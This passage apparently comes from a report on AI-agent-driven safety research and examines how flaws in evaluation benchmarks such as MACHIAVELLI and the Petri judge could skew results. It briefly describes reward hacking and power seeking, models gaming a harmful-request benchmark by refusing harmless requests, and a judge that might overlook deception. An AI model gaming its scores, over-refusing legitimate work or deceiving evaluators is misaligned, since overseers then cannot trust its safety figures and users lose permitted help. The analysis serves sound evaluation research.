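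An error can also affect more than one search. Chen and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text adventure games, both to guide the work on power seeking and as its unseen test. They used another part of MACHIAVELLI as the unseen test for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way people score it. An error in how the games record harm could therefore affect the work on two of the ten faults. For power seeking, the unseen test might not reveal the error, because it comes from the same benchmark that guided the work.

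A benchmark can mislead training even if all its labels are right. In another experiment, the agents tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark of harmful requests. A model can do well on such a benchmark by refusing everything, so a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests too often. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. Without that check, the search would probably have picked a model that refused too much.

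Redoing the work after an error in Petri would take more computing. Petri guided two week-long searches on larger models. Each search used twelve agents with eight graphics processors apiece, or about 16,000 processor-hours. Petri also guided an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours, that version had closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Both figures come from Petri, so if its judge overlooked some kind of deception, the two versions could look equally safe on that point while both scores were wrong. Rescoring the saved conversations with a corrected judge would show how far off the figures were, but the training data that Sonnet chose would still reflect the old judge.
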